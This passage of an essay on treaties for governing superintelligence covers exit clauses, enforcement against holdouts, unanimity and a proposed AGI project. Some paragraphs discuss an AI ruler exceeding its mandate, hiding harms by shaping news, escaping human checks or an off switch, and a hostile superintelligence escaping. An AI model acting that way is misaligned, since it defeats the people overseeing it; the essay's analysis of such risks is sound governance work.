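The United States is now leaving a treaty that every state had joined. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), a notice to the other parties, records its withdrawal from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 27 February 2026. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, and the convention will then no longer be universal. No country had announced such a step before, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026).

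The Senate approved the convention without opposition in 1992, but President Trump did not ask it to approve the exit. American courts have never settled whether a president needs the Senate's consent to leave a treaty. Scholars also disagree about whether the United States could rejoin without a new Senate vote. Oona Hathaway of Yale sees a very strong case that a future president could rely on the 1992 vote, and membership would then resume 90 days after the paperwork was filed. Joanna Depledge of Cambridge believes that a new vote is necessary and that rejoining is impossible for now.

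The decision shows how a right to leave supports consent. Because the other parties could also leave, their staying is some evidence that they still agree. The handover treaty would never produce such evidence. Its 198 ratifications would record what governments thought on the days they ratified, and would look the same a century later even if everyone on Earth had come to hate the result.

### How treaties end

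Finke, whose paper on limiting frontier AI is cited above, also surveyed how past arms and environmental treaties end. None contains criteria that would void the whole treaty once met. Most instead allow a state to withdraw before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

| Treaty | How a party can leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
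| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | The United States, in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year's notice, after three years in force | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months' notice, but not during an armed conflict | Nobody |

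Using an exit clause can start a dispute, as North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did. Finke still thinks states will want an exit clause in a treaty to limit AI, because a government that changes its mind and cannot leave is more likely to cheat.

Finke recommends a five-year term for a treaty that limits the computing power developers may use to train AI. During the term, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties still could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest known construction of a data centre for frontier AI took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

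Finke assumes that NATO countries and China have signed but some others have not. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. A prohibition treaty that every state had joined might therefore reasonably bind its parties as tightly as Article 2 binds the parties to the handover treaty. But the parties to the prohibition would still be in charge and could lift it whenever they all agreed to.

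### A ruler beyond checking

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a right of withdrawal would fix much of what is wrong with the handover treaty. It examines a far more modest arrangement, in which a superintelligent system has authority only over a set task, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions can override or dissolve the system, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it at least tries to do its job.

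Rost tests the arrangement for legitimacy, accountability, correctability, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience. In human institutions, one of these can fail without the others. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target, and replace the leadership. The bank's critics know less than its economists, but enough to judge the results.

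Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination fail together when a ruler is far more capable than the people under it. Citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a decision to accept it as legitimate. A parliament must be able to assess the ruler's performance to hold it to account, and people can contest an abuse of power only if they recognise it as one. All three depend on people's ability to judge the ruler for themselves. Once they lose that ability, a constitution can still contain every safeguard, including an off switch, but no one will know when to use the switch.

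The limits on the ruler's task would also tend to loosen. Legislatures that saw the system do well might lawfully give it more and more tasks. The system might also exceed its mandate in an emergency and win approval afterwards because it had succeeded. Rome limited its dictators to six months in office, and Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, but Rost points out that dictators lived among people who could punish them for staying.

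Rost takes the test's standards from democratic theory, and applying them to an AI that by definition exceeds every voter may seem to guarantee that it fails. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so not everything unelected fails them. A more important uncertainty is whether the AI's reasoning would be hidden from people or beyond human understanding. If it were only hidden, better tools for inspecting AI systems might restore much of people's ability to judge, and Rost accepts that this would substantially change the assessment.

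The argument also seems to underrate what ordinary people can tell from results. Nobody needs to understand an AI's reasoning to notice that the shops are empty or that a neighbour has disappeared. Slower and less visible harms are harder to notice, and a system that shaped the news and the statistics could hide a lot. People might use other AI systems to audit it, but they would then have to decide whether to trust those systems.

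If Rost is even partly right, deleting Article 2 would restore states' legal right to leave but not necessarily their ability to do so. Before a handover, governments would need to settle who could detect that the AI was ruling badly and who could remove it without its cooperation. Assigning those jobs to an institution by treaty would not make it capable of doing them.

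## Dealing with states that stay out or break the treaty

A government can refuse to join a treaty, leave it or secretly break it, and the other governments then have to decide how they may respond. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. Article 35 adds that the state must expressly accept an obligation in writing before it is bound.

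If 197 states struck out Article 3 and brought the handover treaty into force among themselves, the AI would have no legal authority over the remaining state. Treaty rules sometimes bind states outside the treaty by becoming customary law, which develops from what states generally do and accept as law. But custom normally needs repeated practice, and a handover would happen only once. Even an established custom does not usually bind a state that objected from the start and kept objecting.

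### Holdouts, leavers and cheats

*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, following Hovi and colleagues, says a treaty must give states reasons to ratify it, stay in it and comply with it. A state can refuse to ratify, withdraw, or remain a member and break the terms, and the results differ between a ban on superintelligence and a handover to AI.

| State | Legal position | What it could do to a ban | What it could do to the handover treaty |
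|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Has no duties under the treaty | Build superintelligence openly | Keep the treaty from taking effect |
| Withdrawing state | Free once its notice has run out, if the treaty allows exit | Build openly, with equipment it acquired as a member | Nothing lawful, because Article 2 forbids withdrawal |
| Defector | Still has all its duties and is in breach of them | Build in secret | Hide weapons or a rival AI from the appointed system |

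When a state seriously breaches a treaty, the usual legal response is for the other parties to suspend or end it, as Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows. If the treaty banned superintelligence, this response would make the problem worse, because it would free the other parties to start their own superintelligence projects.

Universal ratification may not last either, because new states appear. Lawyers disagree about how far a state that breaks away inherits the treaties of the state it left. If new states inherit none of them, a province could escape the handover treaty by becoming independent, provided the AI allowed it to.

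### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a state need not join a treaty, and that often nobody can make it comply once it has. Most states still comply with most treaties, partly because a state that breaks one may find it harder to make others. Barrett considers free riding by states that stay out a harder problem than noncompliance by members.

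Barrett has modelled that problem since *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In the simplest version, each state decides whether to make an effort, such as cutting its pollution. Each effort gives every state a benefit *b* and costs the state making it *c*. The cost is greater than the benefit to one state but less than the total benefit to all states. If *k* states make the effort, each of them gets *kb* − *c*, and each of the others gets *kb*.

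States that join a treaty do whatever is best for the members as a group, and any state may join or leave. Let *b* be 1 and *c* be 2.5.

1. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so they make no effort.
2. Three members each get 0.5. If one left, the other two would stop, and the leaver would get 0. It stays.
3. Four members each get 1.5. If one left, the other three would carry on, and the leaver would get 3. It leaves.

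The stable group therefore has three members. In general, it is the smallest group that gains anything by acting, and its size is *c*/*b* rounded up to a whole number.

With 198 states, the three members would get 0.5 each and the 195 outsiders 3 each. If every state took part, each would get 195.5. The stable treaty therefore achieves about 1.5 per cent of the total benefit of full participation. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through a variant with ten countries, in which each further cut in pollution costs more than the one before. Again three countries sign. Their treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would have raised it to 200,000.

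A large group can be stable in the simple model, but only when its members gain very little. If *c* were 197.5, the effort would be worthwhile only if all 198 states joined, and each would gain 0.5. Paying outsiders to join does not solve the problem, because each payer would rather somebody else paid.

A trade penalty can solve it. Suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, so that each outsider loses 0.1 per member. When *k* states are in, another state gets (*k* + 1) − 2.5 by joining and *k* − 0.1*k* by staying out. Joining is better once *k* is above 15. With 16 members, an outsider gets 14.5 by joining and 14.4 by staying out, and the gap widens with every new member until all 198 states are in. But with ten members, an outsider gets only 8.5 by joining and 9 by staying out, so a treaty that starts too small may stay small.

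*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) therefore considers a treaty that takes effect only once membership has passed this tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg think the Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked this way, and cite a 2015 study by Wagner which found that early ratifications prompted later ones. Wagner's result contradicts the finding of Beron and colleagues that most countries paid little attention to each other.

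The arithmetic assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a promise not to retaliate is hard to believe, which makes the penalty risky. In their laboratory experiment, groups tried to link trade to the common goal less often when this required a majority vote than when any one player could do it, but they coordinated more often and did better overall.

Article 3 of the handover treaty deals with free riding in another way, by requiring all 198 states to join before anything happens. A state that stays out then gains nothing, so each state in the example would be choosing between 195.5 and 0. But the other 197 could still get 194.5 each by going ahead without the last one, so their threat to do nothing is not very convincing. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, argues that if states are not quite as calculating as the usual models assume, they will often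 do better with a treaty that needs everyone, even if it requires less of each. Governments can require less of each other in a pollution treaty by agreeing to a smaller cut, but it is hard to see how they could do so in a treaty that gives an AI final authority.

### Voting without police

Governments voting in an international organisation have the same problem, since nobody can force the losers to comply. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) modelled voting without outside enforcement and found that unanimity was the best rule under a wide range of conditions. Earlier models assumed that members would comply with any vote, and could not easily explain why so many organisations require unanimity.

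Majority rule requires an outvoted state to act against its own interests. It will comply only if it expects to gain more from the organisation's later decisions than it loses now. Suppose complying would leave it 5 worse off today, while staying in good standing is worth 1 a year from next year on. If it values each year's benefit at 90 per cent of the previous year's, the future benefits are worth 9 and it complies. If it values each year's at 80 per cent, they are worth 4 and it refuses. Under unanimity no state is outvoted, so no state has to make this calculation.

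This practical case for unanimity does not depend on any right to refuse. It is especially strong for a vote on a handover, because afterwards the states would have few important decisions left to make together, so an outvoted state would lose little by defying the result. But the case applies only until the handover, because an AI with final authority could presumably enforce its own decisions and would then have no practical need for anyone's agreement.

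### North Korea

North Korea has in turn broken the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, withdrawn from it and remained outside it. It joined in December 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and early the next year the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

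The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. On 10 January 2003, after the United States had accused it of secretly enriching uranium, North Korea announced that it was lifting the suspension and would be out of the treaty the next day.

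Other governments objected that a suspended notice cannot resume ten years later, and that a state should not be able to break a treaty and then avoid the consequences by leaving. The parties have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. When they met in the spring of 2003, the chair kept the country's nameplate so that nobody had to decide whether to display it. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

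North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017, and the council extended the sanctions to its exports of coal, seafood and textiles and to most of its fuel imports. Outside experts now estimate that North Korea has about 50 warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

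The Security Council could impose the sanctions whether or not North Korea was still a party to the non-proliferation treaty, because North Korea had joined the United Nations in 1991 and every member promises in the Charter to carry out the council's decisions. The council therefore relied on North Korea's consent to one treaty to coerce it after it had rejected another. It could do the same to a state that rejected a ban on superintelligence, as long as none of the five permanent members used its veto. But the council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after its first nuclear test, and sanctions imposed after someone builds the first superintelligence might come too late.

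### A draft ban for members and outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, has proposed a much stricter design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development, possibly for decades, until it could proceed safely.

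The draft would ban training any AI with more than 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Smaller training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. The parties would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

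States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could buy other advanced chips only if the coalition authorised the sale. They might still rent monitored chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues say the coalition could stop that too. These restrictions would be unusually effective because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Most states outside the treaty could not replace these supplies or retaliate with similar restrictions.

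If denying chips is not enough, Article XII allows "Protective Actions". A party with credible evidence that a state or anyone else is building or about to build superintelligence may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The target may be a party or a non-party. Except in emergencies, the attacker must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must keep the action proportionate, publish its reasons, say what would end the action, and seek no territory or change of government. The coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, reviews each action.

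A state may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains a possible target after it leaves. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but they admit that the consequences did not stop North Korea.

A government that signs gets access to chips, but the coalition claims a right to stop any government from building superintelligence, whether or not it signs. Taiwan is an example of a gentler way to include an outsider. It is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

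The draft is weakest at constraining its own leaders, the United States and China. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so either country can block a challenge inspection of its own sites. The council can also amend the treaty without asking the other parties. Parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but that promise does not bind an outside state whose data centre the coalition has bombed.

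### Do states that see the danger need policing?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a treaty would need little enforcement. They start from the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of such a system would be catastrophic, and even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. A state that understood all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected a rival to do so.

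Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. On this view, inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other is holding back, and Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state gets 10 if it and its rival both hold back, 1 if both race, 0 if it holds back while its rival races, and *v* if it races while its rival holds back. It should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least 1/(11 − *v*).

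| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| More than 10 | No confidence is enough |

If racing alone is nearly as bad for a state as racing together, it can hold back even when it thinks its rival is probably cheating. If winning alone would be almost as good for it as mutual restraint, inspectors have to be very good at detecting cheating. A government that thinks winning alone would be better than mutual restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma.

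An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how sure a state may need to be of its rival before it holds back. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system, and it regards every result of that as equally fatal. It therefore builds. Although this government recognises the danger, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build.

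The more states that can build superintelligence, the harder it is to keep all of them from doing so. If ten states could build it and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 60 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each state would have to be about 99 per cent likely to hold back.

Verification would also get harder over time. Katzke and Futerman rely on satellites being able to see the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need, but they accept that better algorithms could change this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place, are unsure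 about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

Concern for reputation would not be enough to ensure compliance. Finke expects it to be the main reason for great powers to comply with a treaty limiting AI, but notes that a good reputation matters most to a state that will keep trading with others. A defector that expected superintelligence to make it supreme might not care about its reputation. Governments also don't control everyone on their territory, as the Chinese factories that made CFC-11 showed.

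*The Manhattan Trap* still gives good reason to think persuasion matters more than punishment. If leaders came to believe that superintelligence would more likely than not destroy their own country, modest inspections might sustain a treaty. But Katzke and Futerman add that fear of war may be enough to enforce the treaty, so they still rely on the threat of force and leave out only the clause authorising force. Their argument also doesn't cover governments that don't believe in the danger. Scher and colleagues wrote Article XII largely for such governments, which are also the least likely to have consented to it.

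### Coercion without consent

A coalition that bombs a data centre in a state that never signed the treaty cannot justify the attack by that state's consent, so it needs another justification. If that justification is strong enough to bind a state that never signed, it would also bind the parties even if they had not signed. Their signatures would still matter for everything the justification leaves open, such as how many inspections to accept, where to set the limit on training and who pays.

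Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI is not an armed attack. Many lawyers also allow force against an imminent attack, but they read this exception narrowly. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Scher and colleagues list later cases, including the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but these are better evidence of what powerful states do than of what the law allows.

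The moral case for self-defence is better than the legal one. Under the law, states must wait for an attack, because most weapons harm nobody until someone decides to use them. An uncontrollable superintelligence might kill people whatever its builders decided, so states that waited might have no later chance to act. The moral case holds only if the danger is real and close, and a coalition that feared losing its lead in AI would be tempted to exaggerate the danger.

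A duty not to impose grave risks on others fits the problem more closely, because it doesn't require an attack or bad intentions. A man who stores dynamite in a terraced house wrongs his neighbours even if he means well, and they may have it removed although he never promised them anything. International law has a version of this rule. In 1941 a tribunal ruling on fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious damage by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

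Clear and convincing evidence of harm is harder to find for a system that nobody has built than for damage to crops. States also routinely impose serious risks on each other, most obviously with nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone thinks this entitles their neighbours to bomb them. A coalition relying on this duty would have to show that the risk was far greater than those the world already tolerates, use no more force than necessary, and obey the same rule itself. The draft treaty explicitly requires force to be proportionate, but it does less to ensure that the coalition's own members obey the rule, since the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves.

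A third possible ground is Kant's idea of a duty to submit to a common legal order. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he held that people may force one another to leave a condition without common laws and judges. If the same were true of states, those that wanted a common law on superintelligence could compel the rest to accept one. But in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he had argued that states may not force one another under a wider constitution, because they already have laws of their own, and had proposed a voluntary league instead.

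Some of Kant's readers, including Jürgen Habermas, think a voluntary league is too weak for the job he gave it. Even on their view, Kant's argument supports an impartial public authority. A treaty under which each party judges the evidence and sends its own bombers is closer to the state of nature that Kant wanted people to leave.

The duty not to impose grave risk is therefore the best ground for forcing a ban on a state outside the treaty, and self-defence also supports it when the danger is close. These grounds might justify stopping a training run that could end in superintelligence, but they don't justify everything in the draft. A country that never signed does not endanger anyone merely by declining to register a cluster of 17 chips. Refusing to sell it more chips needs much less justification than an air strike, since nobody has a general right to buy them.

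### When the outsider refuses a handover

None of these grounds supports forcing a handover nearly as well. A state that refuses to let an AI rule it isn't attacking anyone. If it were also building a dangerous system of its own, other states might be entitled to stop that project, but they could do so and still leave the country to govern itself.

The duty not to impose grave risk counts against the coalition. Putting an AI in charge of an unwilling country would expose that country's people to whatever the AI later did, with no way to reverse the decision. Supporters can answer that human governments also impose grave risks, above all the risk of nuclear war. That might justify pressing them to disarm, but it would not justify taking control of their schools, courts and budgets as well, and many states that might refuse a handover have no nuclear weapons.

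Kant's argument does not help the coalition either, even if it applies to states. Kant argues that people may force one another to live under common laws that bind them all, but Article 1 would put everyone under a ruler that is not bound by any law.

Even an emergency, which would make the best case for coercion, would not justify forcing a state to accept the handover treaty. Suppose a hostile superintelligence had escaped, and only a trusted AI with access to every country's networks could contain it. A government that refused access might then be endangering everyone, and the others could have good reason to override it. But they would need that access only to contain the superintelligence, and only while the danger lasted, whereas the treaty gives the AI permanent authority over everything.

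The willing states might leave the last one alone and hand over only their own territory. The last state would then face an AI that nobody could control and that had the resources of 197 countries. If a coalition may use force to stop others from building an uncontrollable AI nearby, the last state could claim the same right against the coalition.

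## Weaker rules than unanimity

Several international lawyers argue that a large majority of states should be able to bind the rest, through an agreed procedure, on problems such as pollution, overfishing and terrorism, where one state's refusal can spoil the result for everyone. Supporters of a handover to AI could make the same argument, because a handover would also affect everyone.

### The case against consent

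*Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) starts with a state whose factories pollute its neighbour. Suppose cleaner factories would cost the polluter 10 and save the neighbour 30. Together the two states would be 20 better off, but the polluter would be worse off and can refuse. The change is a *Kaldor-Hicks improvement*, meaning that the winners gain more than the losers lose. If every state must consent, only *Pareto improvements* get through, which are changes that benefit somebody and harm nobody.

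The neighbour could pay the polluter 15, and then both would gain. Similarly, when poor countries kept refusing stronger patent and copyright rules, rich countries moved the subject into the talks that created the World Trade Organization and offered better access to their markets in return. Guzman acknowledges a less favourable interpretation, that poor countries agreed because the new organisation was replacing the old trading system and they could not keep what they had. Such bargains also get harder as the number of states grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original trade agreement in the 1940s, while more than 150 took part in the Doha round, which began in 2001 and never produced the broad agreement they wanted.

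Guzman considers three reasons for requiring consent. The first is that states may ignore rules they never accepted, but a rule that states often break can still do good, as the ban on war crimes does. The second is that consent makes rules legitimate, but hardly anyone would consider a parliament more legitimate if it needed unanimity to pass a law. The third is that consent protects states from harmful rules. Guzman accepts this but thinks the protection isn't worth the many useful rules that requiring consent also blocks. Buchanan and Tullock described the same trade-off, between external costs and decision costs.

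*Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer, 2007) describes a trade-off between participation and compliance. Treaties have a participation deficit when important states stay out, and a compliance deficit because nobody can force the members to obey. Binding states without their consent reduces the participation deficit but can make compliance worse.

Helfer calls a rule nonconsensual if it binds members of a treaty or organisation that have not accepted it. Montreal's adjustments fit this definition, as do some amendments to the rules of the International Monetary Fund, which bind dissenters once three fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, approve them. Helfer argues that the distinction matters even if joining counts as consent, because members can often still disobey in practice and have more reason to disobey an obligation they did not choose. For some problems,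 though, each state benefits from complying once the rule and the institutions around it exist, so a majority can bind the others without much loss of compliance.

Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, describes how criticism of state consent has changed. In the 1990s critics objected mostly on moral grounds, often in the name of human rights. Since then they have more often complained that it obstructs global public goods, which are benefits, such as a stable climate, that reach everyone, even those who did nothing to provide them. Many of these critics want, and expect, powerful institutions that decide by majority vote. Krisch has some sympathy with them but finds their argument one-sided because it neglects who ought to decide what.

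When states can't all agree, the decision may fall to the most powerful of them rather than to a majority. This happened in competition law, one of Krisch's subjects. Governments never agreed on a world treaty against cartels. Since 1945, American courts have applied American law to foreign companies whose conduct affects the American market, and European authorities later did much the same. The governments of the largest markets ended up making rules for everyone else. Likewise, if a small state blocks a treaty on AI, a powerful state or company may decide the matter anyway.

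The political theorist Carmen Pavel argues in *The ethics of state consent to international law* (2025) that the value of sovereignty is a reason to limit the role of consent, because a state's independence is insecure if its neighbours are free to reject the rules that protect it, such as respect for borders and non-interference. Pavel therefore proposes that states revise the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to include basic rights and duties that no state could decline. Like the duty not to impose grave risks on others, this argument supports a compulsory ban on superintelligence but not a compulsory handover, which would take away the independence that Pavel's rules are meant to protect.

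### When a mistake is permanent

Guzman's proposal affects states that would bear "small costs" for the general good. They could still ignore an international organisation's recommendation or leave the organisation, and the members together could change its rules or close it down. A state outvoted on the handover treaty would have none of these remedies, and any compensation would be up to the AI.

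Guzman proposes only that governments give more weight to "soft law", the recommendations and guidelines that influence states without legally binding them. Guzman rejects any "limitless delegation" of authority to an international body, and Article 1 of the handover treaty delegates authority with almost no limits.

Whether a handover is permanent can also change which decision is best, even when people agree about the risks. Suppose everyone thinks a handover has a 90 per cent chance of benefiting humanity by 100 units and a 10 per cent chance of harming it by 1,000. Ten years of research would show which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth.

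- A permanent handover now is worth 90 − 100 = −10.
- Waiting, and then going ahead only if the research is favourable, is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81.
- A handover now that people could cancel after losing only 20 is worth 90 − 2 = 88.

A state that delayed the permanent handover would help the others, but one that blocked the handover they could cancel would leave them worse off by 7. The numbers are invented, and waiting helps only if the research settles the matter.

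The people of a dictatorship have a further reason to object to a permanent handover. Pavel thinks international law can respect their capacity to govern themselves someday, even while a dictator prevents it. If other states bound them to an AI forever, they would never govern themselves.

None of this shows that the required majority should be exactly 100 per cent. The argument from permanence is just as strong for a minority of 60 states as for a single one, and someone who accepts it might settle for the consent of nine tenths of all states and a long trial period.

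### Amending the UN Charter

Most UN members can already change the obligations of all of them by amending the UN Charter. Under Article 108, in *Chapter XVIII*, two thirds of the members must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly. It binds every member once two thirds have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN has 193 members, so 129 ratifications are enough, and an amendment could bind as many as 64 states that had refused it.

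The General Assembly first used this procedure in December 1963, when it voted to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, largely to make room for newly independent states in Africa and Asia. According to United Nations voting records, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. No state can veto an amendment at that stage, and all five permanent members later ratified these amendments. They took effect for every member on 31 August 1965, although the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* lists only 107 states as parties to them.

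So a government with a veto may vote against a change and still ratify it rather than block what most of the world wants. But those amendments kept the vetoes, which no permanent member of the Security Council can lose without its consent. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the Council now needs nine votes for a decision instead of seven, and except on procedural matters these must still include all five permanent members.

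An unequal veto also continues to reflect the circumstances in which states created it. The Charter gives vetoes to the main victors of the Second World War. India, the most populous country, has no veto, and neither does the Netherlands, where the chip-machine maker ASML is based. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have one, but for reasons unrelated to AI. States without a veto can block an amendment only if at least 65 of them reject it. The 65 least populous members, which together have less than 3 per cent of the world's people, could do so.

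Supporters of a handover might try to write Article 1 into the Charter, which would need 129 ratifications instead of every state's. The rules on peremptory norms would still apply, and so might an understanding recorded in 1945 at the San Francisco conference, which drafted the Charter. The conference generally expected membership to last, but it agreed that a member need not stay if an amendment changed its rights and obligations without its agreement and it could not accept the change.

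Weighted voting can give a country a similar veto even if the rules don't name that country. Amendments at the International Monetary Fund need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has more than 15 per cent. It is the only country that can block an amendment alone, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

### A project with a majority shareholder

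William MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project would reward countries in good standing and cut the others out of AI-related trade. It would also give the United States special power. As Forethought describes the plan, each country's votes depend on its equity.

| Shareholder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders (Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom) | 15% together |
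| All countries in good standing | 10% together |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% together |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the principles it must follow, deciding when to deploy a model, and amending the treaty. The rules are meant to give other countries meaningful influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

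No major decision could pass without the United States, because all the other countries together have only 48 per cent. The nine founders have 67 per cent, just over two thirds, so they could outvote every other country on what the AI should value. The American share of the votes might be larger than 52 per cent, because companies can buy equity but get no votes with it. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the rule counted only shares with votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent. That is more than two thirds, so the only remaining check would be the requirement that five other founders agree.

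MacAskill concedes that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, whose absence could lead to a race or a conflict. MacAskill still prefers the smaller project because it is more feasible, requires fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, and is less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, give further reasons. If AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gain such an advantage that it turns into a world government, whether or not anyone intended this. Its rules would then be the nearest thing the world had to a constitution. They argue that this possibility favours a coalition of democracies over a global democracy, though they don't claim that it settles the matter:

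1. The United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy, and if others push hard for one, it may go ahead alone.
2. A global democracy would add fairly little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. In any case, most of the beings whose interests matter have not been born yet.
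3. Voters elsewhere may be more open to authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent.

The second reason concerns the variety of views among those in charge, not anyone's right to a say. A farmer in Kenya whom the project excluded would have just as strong a complaint even if the project already represented hundreds of millions of people in rich democracies.

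MacAskill and Hadshar also estimate how much protection a coalition offers. If each leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses, and four leaders would have to act together to make the project autocratic, the chance that all four have such impulses is 0.2⁴, or about 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the chances are independent and that all four must agree. But in MacAskill's plan, the United States can take most decisions alone, and for those the chance is still 20 per cent.

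They want the arrangement to be explicitly temporary, because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government and people may do better later with AI's help. MacAskill's draft requires a definitive agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the deadline holds, this largely answers the objection about permanence.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled the plan, is a precedent. Under its interim rules of 1964, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, or 8.5 per cent after 60 days of disagreement. A permanent agreement replaced these rules in 1973 and required two thirds of the votes for such decisions. But a majority share in some satellites would not have helped the United States resist that change, whereas control of a superintelligence might. MacAskill's plan is meant to guard against this by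 giving all the founding governments access to kill switches and, if technically possible, by splitting the encrypted model between them.

### 190 in favour, 8 against

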